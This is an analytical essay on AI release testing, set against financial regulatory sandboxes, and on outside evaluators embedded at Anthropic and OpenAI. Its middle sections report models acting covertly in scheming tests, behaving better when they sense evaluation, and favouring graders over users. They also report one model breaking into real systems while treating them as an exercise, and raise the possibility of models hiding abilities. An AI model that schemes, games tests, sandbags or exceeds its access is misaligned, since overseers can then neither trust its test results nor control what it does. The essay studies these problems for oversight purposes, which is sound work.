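The business around MaNaDr's product changed as patient numbers rose and income per patient fell. Similarly, German apps that spread through advertising may reach patients unlike those in the trials.

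Singapore's ministry counted complaints and OpenAI counted thumbs-up ratings, so both wrongly treated customer satisfaction as evidence that customers were well served.

Other firms ran successful trials but had no lawful way to continue, as with Ofgem's first seven. AI developers, by contrast, need no licence to release a model in the United States, so no law requires them to show that a test succeeded. When the government took Fable 5 offline, no published rule described how the model could return.

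A stricter pass mark would have helped with only some of these failures. It would have delayed Xinja, and a test for flattery would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update. MaNaDr might have passed any test in 2021, because its rapid growth came later. Volt differs from the other cases because it ran out of investors.

### What a clean test can prove

If a product fails at random in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

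If all 250 prescriptions in one of Utah's drug groups were free of serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 1.2%, so the next 100,000 renewals could still include up to 1,200 serious errors. To lower the bound to 10 in 100,000, physicians would have to check 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error.

Singapore's 40,000 consultations without a major complaint put the upper bound on the rate much lower, at 7 or 8 major complaints per 100,000 consultations. That bound may have been correct, but it applies only to reported harm, and only while the service and its patients stay the same.

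The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Emergent's 165 customers would give a bound of 1.8%, but they lived in four buildings, and the most likely errors come from a building's wiring, so the relevant *n* is 4. The shortcut doesn't work with so few cases. Under the full formula, four clean buildings are compatible with faults in up to 53% of buildings.

AI models have this problem in an extreme form, because every copy of a model has the same weights. If the model misjudges one kind of request, it will tend to do so for everyone who makes that request. A test of 250 prompts that covers only 50 kinds of request may provide little more evidence than 50 cases, which would raise the bound from 1.2% to about 6%. The failures also reach users at about the same time, whereas human advisers make different mistakes on different days. The update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached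 all its users within two days.

For jailbreaks, the formula is misleading. In a private competition, 2,000 attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards failed, which would put the success rate below 0.15% if attempts were random. But attackers choose their prompts, learn from each refusal and share what works. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets through. A tester who tries 2,000 at random has a 98% chance of finding nothing, while a criminal whose software tries 500,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works. Once that prompt is public, it will work for nearly everyone until the developer blocks it.

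A more useful measure is how much time and skill an attack takes, as in the UK AI Security Institute's results for Fable 5. A developer can use such figures to compare two sets of safeguards, but nobody can convert them into a probability of harm without knowing who will attack and how hard they will try.

### Where the comparison with sandboxes breaks down

A sandbox usually ends with permission for one firm to do one thing, such as Doctronic's AI renewing certain prescriptions. People can ask Fable 5 for almost anything, so nobody can test every use. Developers can respond by basing the release decision on only some of the model's risks. Anthropic's thresholds cover a few severe harms, and a medical regulator can still decide whether the same model may prescribe drugs.

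This works for dangers that somebody has already listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores measure written commitments, so they may not reflect everything a company does.

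A cap on customers is also less useful when a product can harm people who never use it. One of GPT-5.6's 20 or so approved customers could in principle have attacked a hospital, and the models that broke into real companies during tests were not serving customers. Other products can harm outsiders too. The panel that wanted a lower limit for Emergent worried about the total error in a system that every electricity supplier shared. For an AI model, the equivalent is to limit what it can reach, by vetting its users and isolating its test machines.

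Those limits have to start long before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Financial regulators have little experience of harm before launch, because a bank that has not opened cannot lose its customers' deposits.

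An open release is a poor kind of trial because nobody can recall downloaded weights. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so it could offer a hosted version for several months before publishing the weights. That would expose ordinary faults but reveal much less about what people could do after removing the safeguards. To find that out, testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves.

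Holding a model back achieves less once rivals release similar ones. Bank regulators rarely face this problem because competing banks need a licence too. The study of company policies found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. An absolute limit on acceptable risk would prevent this, but all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining one.

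Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests applying the same rule to rivals. Under "release gate regulation", independent bodies would test potentially high-risk models. A regulator could then decide whether to authorise their release, and could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if the results were not good enough. Belfield would select models by the computing power used to train them, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

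Belfield expected each of a few companies to train such a model only once or twice a year, which would make individual review practical. The pace may now be too fast for that. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, though some may not have needed a new training run of that size. A national gate also cannot stop a foreign developer, but it could still give defenders time to fix software, as Glasswing was meant to do.

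Some scholars doubt sandboxes are a good model even for finance. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, has warned that they can sacrifice consumer protection for innovation, and that regulators competing to attract firms may lower their standards. The British and Australian cases give little support to the first concern, since British customers kept their ordinary rights and Australian depositors got their money back. The second is harder to dismiss, because the FCA judged its sandbox largely by whether firms got funding, obtained licences and survived, and worry about competition with China delayed President Trump's order on AI testing.

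### Models that recognise a test

Regulators have already dealt with products that could detect a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during laboratory tests, and researchers noticed the difference when they measured the cars' emissions on the road. A language model may behave differently under test even if nobody programmed it to.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A 2025 study from that collaboration trained models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert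 actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

Later joint work found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the related point that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to game the tests that companies report. If a developer repeatedly trains against the test it uses to decide on deployment, the test will gradually become uninformative.

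A model that mistakes reality for a test can also be dangerous. When Mythos 5 broke into real systems in 2026, it treated them in its reasoning as part of an exercise. A model that behaves well only when tested will look safer than it is, while one that is reckless because it takes nothing to be real may look worse than it would in ordinary use. Testers need to know whether the model took its situation for a test before they can interpret either result.

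Firms also behave better when a regulator is watching, and a similar remedy applies to firms and AI models, which is to keep measuring their behaviour under ordinary conditions after they leave supervised testing. Researchers can also give a model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results. This will not expose a model that recognises both versions as tests, and waiting for evidence from real use is a poor plan if the first failure could be catastrophic.

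Many safety judgements have so far rested on models being unable to do severe harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three reviewers at the evaluator METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models' own misbehaviour posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. If they are right, Anthropic has to make the argument from limited abilities again for each more capable model, and a model that hides its abilities during tests would undermine it.

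### Who holds the evidence

An FCA case officer relies heavily on what the firm reports, and the public sees little of it. But the FCA can refuse to lift the firm's limits, so the firm has a strong reason to cooperate. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators see far more of the companies' work, but did not give them any such power.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them. METR does not normally see customer data, legally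 privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

METR published two reviews on 5 November, based on a period of high access that had begun in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. An outsider with only published test scores could hardly have made that challenge.

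The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could describe the gaps, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the conclusions for themselves.

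Jurkovic and his co-reviewers had worked under terms that looked worse, since Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. The company removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that evaluators with deeper access will learn more that they cannot publish.

OpenAI began a narrower programme a month after Anthropic. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. According to a condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI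 refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, due to start in early December. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish results about such models. A model awaiting release presumably counts as internal, so the public would hear nothing about it from Transluce until OpenAI had decided whether to release it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and could in principle raise objections before that decision.

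| | FCA case officer | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Firm's reports under an agreed plan | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff | A few models and selected tests |
| Publication | Proposals stay confidential | No company veto, but redactions | Two reports, with possible redactions | Own report, nothing on internal models |
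| Power over release | FCA can keep the limits | None | None | None |

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce, too, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A short pilot is a reasonable start, but Von Arx makes a good point about staff, because an evaluator who sees only the documents it asks for may never learn which ones to request.

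How to fund evaluators and keep them independent is also unsettled. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took none for its work at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better.

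Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only such authority as Anthropic can revoke. Gyges is right about authority, which makes bank examiners hard to ignore. But authority is not enough, since the CFPB had authority over Upstart and still did not determine whether the company's model was lawful.

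The timing of these assessments also limits their influence on a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined companies as a whole, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than to coincide with public releases. This schedule suits risks from internal use, but a company can release a new model between assessments. A regulator could close the gap by requiring a recent outside assessment before each major release. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. EconoTimes lists funding, access and independence among the proposal's topics, but not the power to delay a release.
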